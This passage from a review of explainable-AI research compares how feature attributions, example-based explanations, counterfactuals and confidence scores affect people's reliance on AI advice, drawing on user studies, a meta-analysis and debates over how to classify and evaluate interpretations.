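We can learn more about a display's content when the AI is no better at the task than the person, because agreeing with the AI more often then brings little benefit. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) gave 26 participants tasks of this kind. Half judged whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, based on details such as age, occupation and working hours. The other half read online biographies and chose each person's profession from five options.

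Each participant first judged 16 cases alone, then judged the same cases again in a different order with an AI's help. The researchers deliberately included many of the AI's errors, so it was right on 10 of the 16. For eight cases, participants saw feature attributions from LIME, shown as a bar chart for incomes and as highlighted words for biographies. For the other eight, they saw the two nearest training examples, with the AI's prediction and the correct answer for each. Participants thought aloud while using the AI.

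| | Income | Profession |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 61.1% | 60.0% |
| AI alone | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Person with AI and feature attributions | 60.6% | 64.4% |
| Person with AI and examples | 71.1% | 71.2% |

People achieved complementary performance on both tasks when they were shown examples. With feature attributions, they did not achieve it on the income task, and their average on the profession task exceeded both baselines by too little to mean much. Chen and colleagues call their numerical results exploratory. The improvement from examples over working alone was statistically significant for professions (p = 0.04) but not for incomes (p = 0.07).

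The difference came from the cases the AI got wrong. When the AI was right, people made 114 correct decisions out of 130 with either display. When it was wrong, they made 34 correct decisions out of 78 with examples, down from 38 when working alone, and 16 out of 78 with feature attributions, down from 31. Feature attributions therefore led people to give up about half of their correct answers in these cases, while examples lowered their accuracy only slightly.

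Part of the reason is that the examples showed the AI's mistakes. In 23 of the 78 cases where the AI was wrong, it had also been wrong on both examples. This never happened when its prediction was right, so two wrong examples were a reliable warning. People correctly overrode the AI in 20 of those 23 cases. In the other 55, they were right only 14 times (25%), hardly better than the 21% they achieved with feature attributions.

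These examples therefore partly served as a confidence score, by showing how reliable the AI was on similar cases. A plain message that the AI had misclassified the two most similar cases might have been just as useful, but Chen and colleagues did not test one. They also had no group that saw the AI's answer without an explanation, so we can't tell whether the examples were more useful than the answer alone or whether adding feature attributions was worse than giving no explanation.

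The recordings suggest that the content of the examples also helped. One participant rejected the AI's guess of "teacher" because the biography mentioned the same kind of art venues as the two examples, who were both professors. Another recognised an organisation from one of the examples and learned that it had to do with teaching. Feature attributions gave participants no outside information of this kind, and participants had trouble judging whether a weight was the right size. The highlighted text also discouraged some participants from reading the whole biography. One complained that the highlights made them "think less", and another described scanning the pink and blue words instead of reading more.

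Feature attributions can also warn that an AI's prediction is unreliable, because the prediction is less certain when the features for and against it are nearly balanced. Only a few participants noticed this. The balance was also a weaker signal, since the features were often nearly balanced even when the AI was right.

The participants were not typical users. Nearly three-quarters had graduate degrees, and 42% considered themselves experts in machine learning or AI tools. Thinking aloud to a researcher on a video call probably made them more attentive than they would have been alone.

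### Similar photographs without labels

*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) tested highlights and examples on 274 people without asking them to think aloud. Participants identified the species of birds in 12 photographs, using a reference picture of each species. They then saw an AI's suggestion and could revise their answer. The AI was right on 7 of the 12 photographs (58%), close to people's own accuracy.

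The first group saw only the suggestion. The second also saw highlights from SHAP, and the third saw the two training photographs that the network represented most similarly. The fourth saw those two photographs with SHAP highlights on them.

| Explanation | First answer correct | Final answer correct | Switched to correct advice | Kept correct answer despite wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.7% | 66.9% | 41.1% | 88.8% |
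| Highlights | 61.4% | 65.5% | 33.1% | 83.7% |
| Examples | 58.1% | 65.4% | 49.0% | 79.3% |
| Both | 57.8% | 63.4% | 50.4% | 72.7% |

All four groups achieved complementary performance. The group with no explanation had the highest final accuracy, but the differences between groups were small. The last two columns show that people given examples accepted more good advice but also more bad advice, so the two effects largely cancelled out.

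In a second part of their study, Casolin and colleagues hid the AI's suggestion and asked people to guess it from the explanation. When the AI was wrong and both example photographs showed the species it had chosen, people with examples guessed its answer correctly about 34 percentage points more often than people with highlights. When the AI was right but only one photograph matched its answer, they did so about 29 points less often. Similar photographs are a good guide to the AI's answer if they all show the same species, but they don't show whether that answer is correct.

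This helps explain the results of the first part, where the AI was wrong on five photographs. For four of them, both examples showed the species it had wrongly suggested, so a participant who compared those birds with the one in question would have seen two convincing matches. People could therefore be misled even if they understood what the AI was suggesting.

Chen and colleagues had shown people the labels and the AI's past predictions. Casolin and colleagues left both out because highlights contain no such information and they wanted to compare the two forms fairly. That was reasonable, but it removed the feature that had been most useful in the earlier study. A developer who wants to help people catch errors has no reason to remove it. The two studies also used different tasks and participants, so the missing labels may not be the only reason their results differed.

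Adding highlights to the example photographs didn't clearly help either. Casolin and colleagues found too little evidence of a difference between people who saw both and people who saw only the examples, and suggest that the combination may have been too much information. The highlights and examples came from the same network and were meant to carry equivalent information, so the highlights could mostly repeat the examples.

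### Loan decisions with a confidence score

Few comparisons of highlights and examples also study the effects of the AI's confidence. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*, did so with 288 people who each decided on eight loan applications. Some had no help, and others saw the AI's prediction, its confidence in that prediction and its overall accuracy. Four of the groups also saw an explanation in one of these styles:

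- similar past applications
- the contribution of each feature
- an if-then rule
- a counterfactual, which describes a change to the application that would have changed the prediction

People followed the AI more often when its confidence was high, and they found those decisions less mentally demanding. They were no more accurate with feature contributions than with the other kinds of help. Counterfactuals improved overall accuracy, even though people found them harder to understand. When the AI was right, counterfactuals also increased reliance on it and reduced mental effort.

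One possible reason is that a counterfactual gives people something specific to judge. For example, if an application would have succeeded with a slightly smaller loan, a participant can see how close the decision was. That would make the counterfactual partly an uncertainty display, but Cau and Spano did not set out to test this explanation.

Participants said they gave the most weight to the details of the application, then to the explanation, and the least to the information about the AI. This is hard to reconcile with the strong effect of the AI's confidence. They may not have realised how much the confidence score influenced them. It's also possible that the applications on which the AI was confident were clearer, so people would have reached the same decision anyway.

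The study compares high confidence with low confidence but doesn't compare displays with and without confidence scores, so we can't tell from it how much a score adds to a bare prediction. Cau and Spano describe a 2020 income-prediction experiment that did address this. People followed the AI more often when it was more confident, but the experiment found no evidence that seeing the scores made their decisions more accurate.

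Confidence can also change how people respond to the other forms. In an earlier stock-trading experiment that Cau and Spano cite, people followed a confident but wrong AI more often when its advice was explained with examples than with feature contributions or rules. A study's ranking of the forms might therefore depend on which level of confidence it shows.

### Combining the results

These experiments differ in so many ways that an average over many more is useful. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (XAI is short for explainable AI), combined 33 studies from 27 articles. All of them measured how many decisions people got right when choosing between set options, and all assigned different people to different displays. The second requirement excludes experiments like the 2019 quiz and the study by Chen and colleagues, in which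 each person used several displays.

The studies used different tasks, so Haag converted their results to a common unit, the standardised mean difference. This is the difference between two groups' average accuracy divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals within the groups vary:

standardised difference = (average with explanation − average without) / standard deviation

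Haag measured differences with Hedges' *g*, which includes a correction for small groups. People who had both AI advice and an explanation scored 0.52 higher than people who had no help. Most of that gain probably came from the advice, since people with both scored only 0.09 higher than people with AI advice alone (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16).

In the bird study, final accuracy among people who saw no explanation had a standard deviation of 19.3 percentage points. A gain of 0.09 standard deviations would therefore be only about 1.7 points, or one more bird identified correctly in about 60 photographs. The heatmaps in the hotel study raised accuracy by ten points, but that task combined an unusually accurate model with people who could do no better than guess.

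Haag also calculated the gain over AI advice alone for each kind of explanation:

| Explanation | Standardised gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Examples | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Counterfactuals | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

Only the gain from feature attribution is statistically significant, but the interval for examples is much wider and contains the whole interval for feature attribution. Examples could therefore be considerably better than highlights or somewhat harmful. A direct test found no significant difference between the three kinds (p = 0.49). These studies are not enough to rank them or to show that they are equally good.

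An average for "examples" also mixes displays that work in different ways. The experiments above suggest that an example's effect depends on whether it comes with the correct answer, the model's own prediction or neither. If labelled examples helped people and unlabelled ones misled them, the average effect could be close to zero. Haag likewise argues that the benefit of a display probably depends on how well it suits the task, and that the type of explanation is too coarse a category to capture this.

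### Weaker studies report larger gains

Haag rated each study's risk of bias, meaning the risk that flaws in its design or reporting distorted its results. Common problems were missing information about how the researchers assigned people to groups, and the exclusion of participants after assignment. Overall, 17 studies had a low risk, 12 raised some concerns and 4 had a high risk.

| Risk of bias | Standardised gain over AI advice alone |
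|---|---|
| Low | 0.05 |
| Some concerns | 0.11 |
| High | 0.28 |

The gain in the low-risk studies was not statistically significant. When Haag left out the high-risk studies, the overall average fell from 0.09 to 0.07, and its interval then included zero (−0.01 to 0.15). Adding an explanation may therefore help even less than the main result suggests, or not at all.

This pattern calls for caution. Only four studies were in the high-risk group, and they may have differed from the rest in other ways, such as having easier tasks. In the comparison with unaided people, the low-risk studies reported larger gains than those with some concerns (0.62 versus 0.37), but the difference was not significant. Haag also found no sign that researchers had left disappointing results unpublished. A 2024 meta-analysis cited by Guo and colleagues likewise found that explanations did not significantly improve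 people's decisions.

### Why the average leaves out uncertainty

We can't tell from Haag's results how uncertainty displays compare with highlights or examples. The analysis compares feature attribution, examples and counterfactuals each with "AI advice alone", which was a bare prediction in some studies and a prediction with a confidence score in others. It therefore treated confidence scores as part of the baseline and didn't test their effect.

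Suppose that people get 70% right with a bare prediction. A confidence score would raise this by 4 points and highlights by 2. One study adds highlights to the bare prediction and another adds them to a prediction with confidence:

| | Without highlights | With highlights | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare prediction | 70% | 72% | 2 points |
| Prediction with confidence | 74% | 76% | 2 points |

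Both studies correctly find that highlights add 2 points. Neither result includes the 4 points from the confidence score, because the second study gave the score to both groups. Readers could not tell from the measured gains alone that confidence was the more useful display. To find out, researchers would have to compare the 70% with the 74% in one experiment.

Mixing the baselines can also distort the results for the other forms. If highlights and confidence scores help people notice the same doubtful predictions, highlights might add 2 points to a prediction shown alone but nothing to one shown with a confidence score. The average gain would then depend on how many studies in the analysis used each baseline. Haag acknowledges that the mixed baseline may have affected the estimates, but explains that separating the two baselines would have left too few studies for reliable comparisons.

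## Why there is no agreed way to classify and present interpretations

Haag treats confidence scores as part of the AI's advice, whereas Feng and Boyd-Graber count them as an interpretation. Researchers also disagree about where to put counterfactuals, rules and simple models. These choices affect the evidence because they determine which experiments are averaged together and what baseline each display is compared with.

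### Sorting by form, by source or by question

A common alternative to the three forms has only two categories, feature-based and example-based. Casolin and colleagues used these categories in their bird experiment. They work well for comparing highlights with similar photographs, but they leave out uncertainty, which applies to the prediction as a whole.

Haag sorts interpretations by the question a user might ask, using a scheme from Mohseni and colleagues. Someone whose loan application fails could ask:

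- Why did the model refuse me, and why didn't it approve me? Feature attributions answer this by showing what counted for and against the application.
- How does the model decide? The user needs an overview of its logic, such as the general importance of each feature.
- How could I get a different result? A counterfactual gives a change that would have been enough.
- What else gets this result? Similar applications with the same outcome answer this.

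"How sure is the model?" is not on the list, though an applicant might well ask it.

Sheng, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare*, reviewed 43 papers on AI tools for health professionals. They sorted the information on the screen by its role: input to the model, output, explanation, outside knowledge, or background facts about the system. The same four items land in different places under each scheme:

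| | Feng and Boyd-Graber | Features or examples | Haag | Sheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence score | Uncertainty | No place | Part of the AI's advice | Output |
| Highlighted words | Highlighted input | Features | Why, why not or how | Feature attribution |
| Similar past cases | Relevant examples | Examples | What else | Case-based explanation |
| Counterfactual | No place | Either | How to | Case-based explanation |

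A counterfactual can fall on either side of the two-way division between features and examples. Suppose a model refuses a loan of $20,000 and would have approved $17,000. The screen could show the whole altered application, which looks like an example, or only the change, which shows the applicant which feature mattered. Real cases also differ from invented ones, because a past applicant who borrowed $17,000 and repaid it is evidence about borrowers, while an application made up by a program is evidence only about the model.

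Rules are just as hard to classify. An anchor is a rule that determines the prediction regardless of the other features, such as "approve anyone with an income above $60,000 and no missed payments". Haag groups anchors with counterfactuals, as their logical opposite, because anchors describe changes that would not alter the result. Other researchers give rules their own category. Researchers also disagree about what examples explain. Haag lists them as explaining the whole model, while Sheng and colleagues list them as explaining a single prediction.

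### Models that people can read directly

Some models seem to need no added interpretation. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, and a user can read the path that led to the answer. Feng and Boyd-Graber describe such a model's interpretation as built into its prediction. Lipton (2016) calls this property transparency in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*. He contrasts it with post-hoc explanation, which draws information from a trained model without necessarily showing how it works.

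Lipton denies that trees, rules and linear models are automatically transparent. A tree with ten levels can contain 1,023 questions, although each prediction uses only ten of them. A user could follow one decision and still not know how the model handles other inputs. A large enough tree may be harder to understand than a small neural network.

Linear models have readable weights, but the weights depend on which other features the developer included. Lipton mentions flu and vaccination, and some invented numbers show the problem:

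| | Flu among vaccinated people | Flu among unvaccinated people |
|---|---|---|
| Older | 16 of 80 (20%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| Younger | 1 of 20 (5%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| Everyone | 17 of 100 (17%) | 14 of 100 (14%) |

Vaccinated people get less flu in both age groups, but more flu overall because most of them are older. A model would give vaccination a negative weight if its inputs included age, and a positive weight if they didn't. Both weights are easy to read, and a patient who saw only the positive one could draw a dangerous conclusion.

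A readable model makes faithful interpretations easier to produce, but it isn't a fourth form of interpretation, because a designer still has to choose whether to show the path, the weights or something else.

### Is a confidence score an interpretation?

One view is that an uncertainty score counts as an explanation because it helps a person judge a prediction. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) supports this view, arguing that an explainable model should include information about its confidence. Some users seem to agree. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) examined 82 user studies. It classifies the model's certainty as a property of the system, not of the explanation, but participants in two of the studies complained that the explanation left it out.

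The other answer is that a score is part of the prediction. The label is the class with the highest probability, so a screen that shows only the label leaves out part of the output. A score also gives no reasons. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, argue that people need explanations when the problem is incompletely specified, which they distinguish from uncertainty. An estimate of a missile's position may be uncertain, but engineers can measure that uncertainty and calculate with it. A bank that wants its loan model to be fair may be unable to write down everything that fairness requires, and it could not learn from a 90% confidence score whether the model discriminates.

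For a person deciding whether to follow one prediction, it is more practical to count confidence as a form of interpretation. Confidence, highlights and examples all help with that decision and take up space on the same screen, so researchers should test confidence against the other two. For someone investigating why a model behaves as it does, a confidence score is only a starting point. Conformal sets are hard to classify either way, because the labels in the set are the prediction and the number of labels indicates the uncertainty.

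### Displays that belong to more than one form

The evidence snippets in the 2019 quiz could contain highlighted words, which Feng and Boyd-Graber treated in their regression as a combination of two forms. But those highlights were in a training document, not in the question, so they explained why the program had retrieved that document as an example, and only indirectly why it gave its answer.

In the medical experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, less probable words had a darker red background. The display looked like feature attribution but showed uncertainty, and it marked words in the model's answer instead of its input. A reader used to ordinary highlights could take the reddest word for the most important one. A designer could also do the reverse and blur a feature-attribution highlight to show that its score is unstable, for example if LIME gives a word 0.30 on one run and 0.10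 on the next. Feng and Boyd-Graber left how to show uncertainty in highlights to future work.

A program can also calculate confidence from examples. Suppose four of the five scans most similar to a patient's were benign. The screen could show "80% benign" or the five scans, and both would come from the same calculation. Feng and Boyd-Graber cite a method of this kind, Deep k-Nearest Neighbors (2018), under interpretation by example, although its subtitle includes both "confident" and "interpretable".

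Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues avoid some of this confusion by separately describing how a program generates each explanation, what content it has, what visual or written format it takes, and whether users can interact with it. Coloured words and a percentage can then have the same content in different formats. But their five types of content (feature importance, examples, counterfactuals, rules and facts about the data) don't include uncertainty, so the red words would have a format but no content category.

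### Interpretability has several aims

Lipton traces much of the disagreement to the word "interpretability". Researchers often call a model interpretable without defining the term, and he concludes that it refers to several ideas. People ask for interpretations when accuracy on test data doesn't capture everything they care about, and they care about different things. Lipton lists trust, finding causes, knowing whether a model will work in new conditions, getting useful information, and making fair and ethical decisions.

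One of his examples is a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia. It predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma, because hospitals had treated them more aggressively and more of them had survived. The prediction was accurate for patients who would get the same treatment. If a hospital used it to decide who needed urgent care, asthma patients would get less treatment and the prediction would no longer be accurate.

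The three forms would help to different degrees here. A confidence score could be high and well calibrated on past patients. Showing similar patients might make the low-risk prediction more convincing, since many of them had asthma and survived, unless their records also mentioned the intensive treatment. A highlight on "asthma" as a reason for low risk would immediately look wrong to a doctor. For a different aim, such as finding precedents for a treatment, similar patients might be the most useful form.

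Aims can also conflict. Lipton notes that the credit-scoring company FICO chose a simple type of model partly because it is interpretable. Borrowers who know how the scoring works can raise their scores without becoming more likely to repay, for example by asking for higher credit limits. Explaining to applicants how to change their scores may therefore make the model less accurate for lenders.

### No correct interpretation to compare with

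Researchers test image classifiers on photographs with known labels. Feng and Boyd-Graber point out that interpretability has no such dataset, because it isn't clear what the right answers would be. One workaround is to treat the weights of a simple model, such as logistic regression, as the correct attributions for a more complex model, and check whether an attribution method recovers them. This is useful only when the two models perform about equally well. Otherwise the complex model must be doing something different, and its correct attributions may differ too.

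This problem is much worse for highlights than for the other forms. Researchers can measure calibration on any labelled data, and they can in principle test an influential example by removing it and retraining the model. They have no equivalent test for how much "Kisangani" contributed to an answer, because the result depends on what replaces the word. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of methods for language models, likewise says that measuring how accurately an interpretation describes the model can be very challenging for input features, though trivial for some other kinds of interpretation.

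### Methods of the same form can disagree

Researchers can't easily settle a conflict between two explanation methods because they have no correct explanation to compare them with. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) compared six explanation methods on four datasets and eight models, and found that the methods often disagreed. It also found that practitioners have no principled, established way to resolve these conflicts, so they may rely on a misleading explanation when choosing which model to use.

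Some disagreements arise because the methods measure different things. Suppose a loan score has two parts. Income adds one point per $50,000, up to one point, and savings add half a point per $50,000, with no maximum. An applicant with an income of $100,000 and savings of $30,000 gets 1 point for income and 0.3 for savings.

| Method | Income | Savings |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, per extra $50,000 | 0 | 0.5 |
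| Integrated gradients, from a baseline of zero | 1 | 0.3 |

The gradient ranks savings higher because more income would no longer change the score. Integrated gradients rank income higher because it contributed most of the points. An applicant who wants a better score needs the gradient, while a loan officer who wants to know where the score came from needs integrated gradients. If a feature is labeled only "most important feature" on the screen, both readers may misunderstand it.

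*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more, with developers controlling how much. Users would then see fewer contradictory highlights. But this changes the model, not the methods, and two methods can agree while both miss something. The paper takes no position on the true value of such explanations and treats them as signals to use alongside other checks.

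Examples have the same problem, since influence methods and text similarity usually pick different documents. A study of "relevant examples" could therefore reach a different result if it used a different method to choose them.

### Tasks and measures that don't match

Doshi-Velez and Kim ask how one could compare a model that uses few features with a model that uses few prototypes. Counting doesn't help, because five highlighted words and five patient records are very different amounts of reading. Their answer is to measure what people can do with an interpretation, and they describe three levels of evaluation:

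| Level | Participants and task | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Real users doing the real task or part of it | Quizbowl players answering new questions with a computer teammate |
| Human-grounded | People doing a simplified task | Participants predicting how a simulated AI will classify wavy lines |
| Functionally grounded | No people; a formal measure stands in for quality | Counting how many features a model uses |

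Tests with real users give the most direct evidence, but they are slow and expensive. Tests on simplified tasks need no experts and let researchers control the difficulty. Formal measures are cheapest, and Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend them mainly for types of model that tests on people have already supported. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* reports that research on language models rarely uses tests with real users.

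The evaluation levels have shifted in meaning. Doshi-Velez and Kim include simplicity among the formal measures at the functional level, whereas *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* uses that level for faithfulness, or how accurately an explanation reflects the model. A two-word highlight could score very well on simplicity and badly on faithfulness, and both results would count as functionally grounded.

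To connect the levels, Doshi-Velez and Kim imagine a table with a row for each real task, a column for each method and people's performance in each cell. Patterns in the table could show which tasks have similar needs, perhaps because they allow the same amount of time or involve the same kind of expertise. Filling the table would be expensive, because ten tasks and twelve methods make 120 cells, which would require 12,000 participants at 100 per cell. Haag's comparison of explanations with AI advice alone drew on about 7,700 participants, across tasks and displays that had not been chosen to fit together.

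Studies differ in what they measure as much as in the tasks they set. Of the 82 healthcare studies that Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues reviewed, 33 measured understanding, about 30 measured trust, 23 measured how well people did the task and 12 measured speed. Most studies used their own questionnaires, and almost none reused questions from earlier work. Researchers usually measured understanding by asking people whether they understood, but people can be wrong about this, as Baer and colleagues found in the wavy-line experiment.

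Even studies that use the same word may measure different things. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues define reliance as willingness to give control to the machine, and only two of the 82 studies covered it in that sense. Some of the others were described as measuring reliance but recorded how much people changed their decisions after seeing the AI's output, which Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues renamed "explanation power". This measure is close to what reliance means in the experiments Raees and Papangelis reviewed.

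Half of the 41 purely quantitative healthcare studies had 16 participants or fewer, so their results would often conflict by chance even if they had all used the same task and measure.

### Variants of a single form

A result for one version of a form may not hold for another. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, tested two versions of the counterfactual. A point counterfactual gives a single alternative, for example that the predicted price would change if a house had 95 m² of floor space. An interval counterfactual gives a range, such as 80 to 95 m². The 236 participants estimated house prices with an AI's prediction, accompanied by a point counterfactual, an interval counterfactual, feature importance scores or no explanation.

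Only people shown intervals made significantly smaller errors than people given no explanation. A researcher who tested counterfactuals only as single points would have found no clear benefit, while one who used intervals would have recommended them. The differences between the three kinds of explanation were not statistically significant, although Röber and colleagues describe intervals as superior. The study therefore provides stronger evidence that intervals help than that they work better than single points.

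The benefit also depended on how it was measured. When participants had to predict the AI's price estimate, no group did significantly better than another. When they could choose between the AI's estimate and their own, those who had seen intervals picked the AI's more often than those who had seen no explanation. That difference disappeared when the experimenters hid three of the ten facts about each house.

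### Cognitive fit theory

Iris Vessey proposed cognitive fit theory in 1991, in work on when people do better with graphs and when with tables. A table of a patient's temperatures is better for finding the exact reading at noon, while a line graph is better for seeing whether the fever is rising. Someone with only the table can still work out the trend, but she has to compare the numbers and picture the trend herself, which takes effort and makes mistakes more likely.

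Haag applies the theory to AI advice. A person combines the task and the display into a mental picture of the problem, then uses that picture to decide. She can use the display directly if it suits the thinking the task requires, but otherwise she has to translate it first. For example, a percentage suits deciding whether to accept an answer, while comparable sales suit estimating what a house is worth.

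The theory predicts no single best format because fit depends on both the task and the display. These invented results show how the ranking can change:

| Task | Accuracy with a percentage | Accuracy with highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether to accept a diagnosis | 75% | 70% |
| Spot a mistyped value in a patient's record | 60% | 70% |

With one study of each task, highlights have a higher average than percentages (70% against 67.5%). With three studies of diagnosis and one of record-checking, percentages have the higher average (71.25% against 70%). An overall ranking would therefore depend partly on which tasks researchers chose to study.

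Haag finds some support in earlier experiments. In a study of medical images, people used less mental effort and performed better with explanations of why the model had chosen an answer than with explanations of how it worked or how to change its output. Counterfactuals have helped in exploratory and learning tasks, which require people to imagine alternatives.

The theory is easy to apply after an experiment, because any failure can be attributed to poor fit. Haag did not find a difference between types of explanation, which is consistent with the theory but also with the simpler idea that most explanations have very little effect. To test the theory fairly, researchers would need to analyse the tasks first, predict which display will work best for each, and then check whether the ranking reverses between tasks as predicted. Haag notes that many studies compare types of explanation without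 considering how well they suit the task. The theory also needs to account for differences between people, since experts and novices playing the same quiz benefited most from different displays.

### Common standards or displays for each user

Common definitions and questionnaires would make it easier to combine studies. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues ask researchers to always use the same name for the same property, even when this is repetitive, and to report results separately for people with different levels of experience. Agreed displays could help users too. A doctor may have several AI tools, and she could easily confuse their displays if red means "evidence for disease" in one and "the model is unsure" in another.

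One argument against a uniform display is that it would suit some users and tasks badly. For example, the best time to show a prediction may vary. Sheng and colleagues describe a pattern called Delayed Prediction, in which clinicians enter their own judgement before they see the AI's prediction, so that it doesn't influence them too early. Nine of the 12 health professionals they interviewed thought this might be especially useful for novices, but three said that in an emergency such as sepsis, a high-risk prediction should appear immediately.

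These positions are compatible if standards cover meanings and measurements but leave the choice of display open. For example, designers could agree that a percentage always means a calibrated probability without having to show a percentage on every screen. Agreeing on definitions would still require settling disputed questions, such as whether confidence counts as part of an explanation.

Sheng and colleagues offer guidance of this flexible kind. They identified 15 types of information and 12 design patterns, each with a problem, a solution and advice on when to use it. They recommend showing confidence beside or over the prediction, and feature attributions beside or over the patient's values. Two of the professionals warned that overlaid colours can be confusing, so users should be able to turn them off.

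Another pattern hides explanations until the user asks for them, which she typically does when she disagrees with the AI. This saves time, but if she and the AI have made the same mistake, she has no reason to look. The selector in the 2022 quiz also limited what people saw, but it chose displays by learning from players' scores.

Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues give advice on evaluation. They suggest that researchers start with the medical task, its users and the data, then consider the AI model and the design of the explanation, and only then choose what to measure. When a study can't recruit enough specialists for statistical analysis, they recommend interviewing a few thoroughly. They acknowledge that researchers still need to test whether the guidelines work in practice.

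Guidance can at least give designers and users something specific to discuss. One designer told Sheng and colleagues about clinicians who wanted to see the evidence for and against an AI's decision. He gave them feature attributions, but they wanted published medical research, which none of the three forms provides. In the same workshop, 14 designers used the patterns to sketch screens from their own projects. They found the patterns helpful, but the workshop did not test whether the resulting screens would help clinicians make better decisions.
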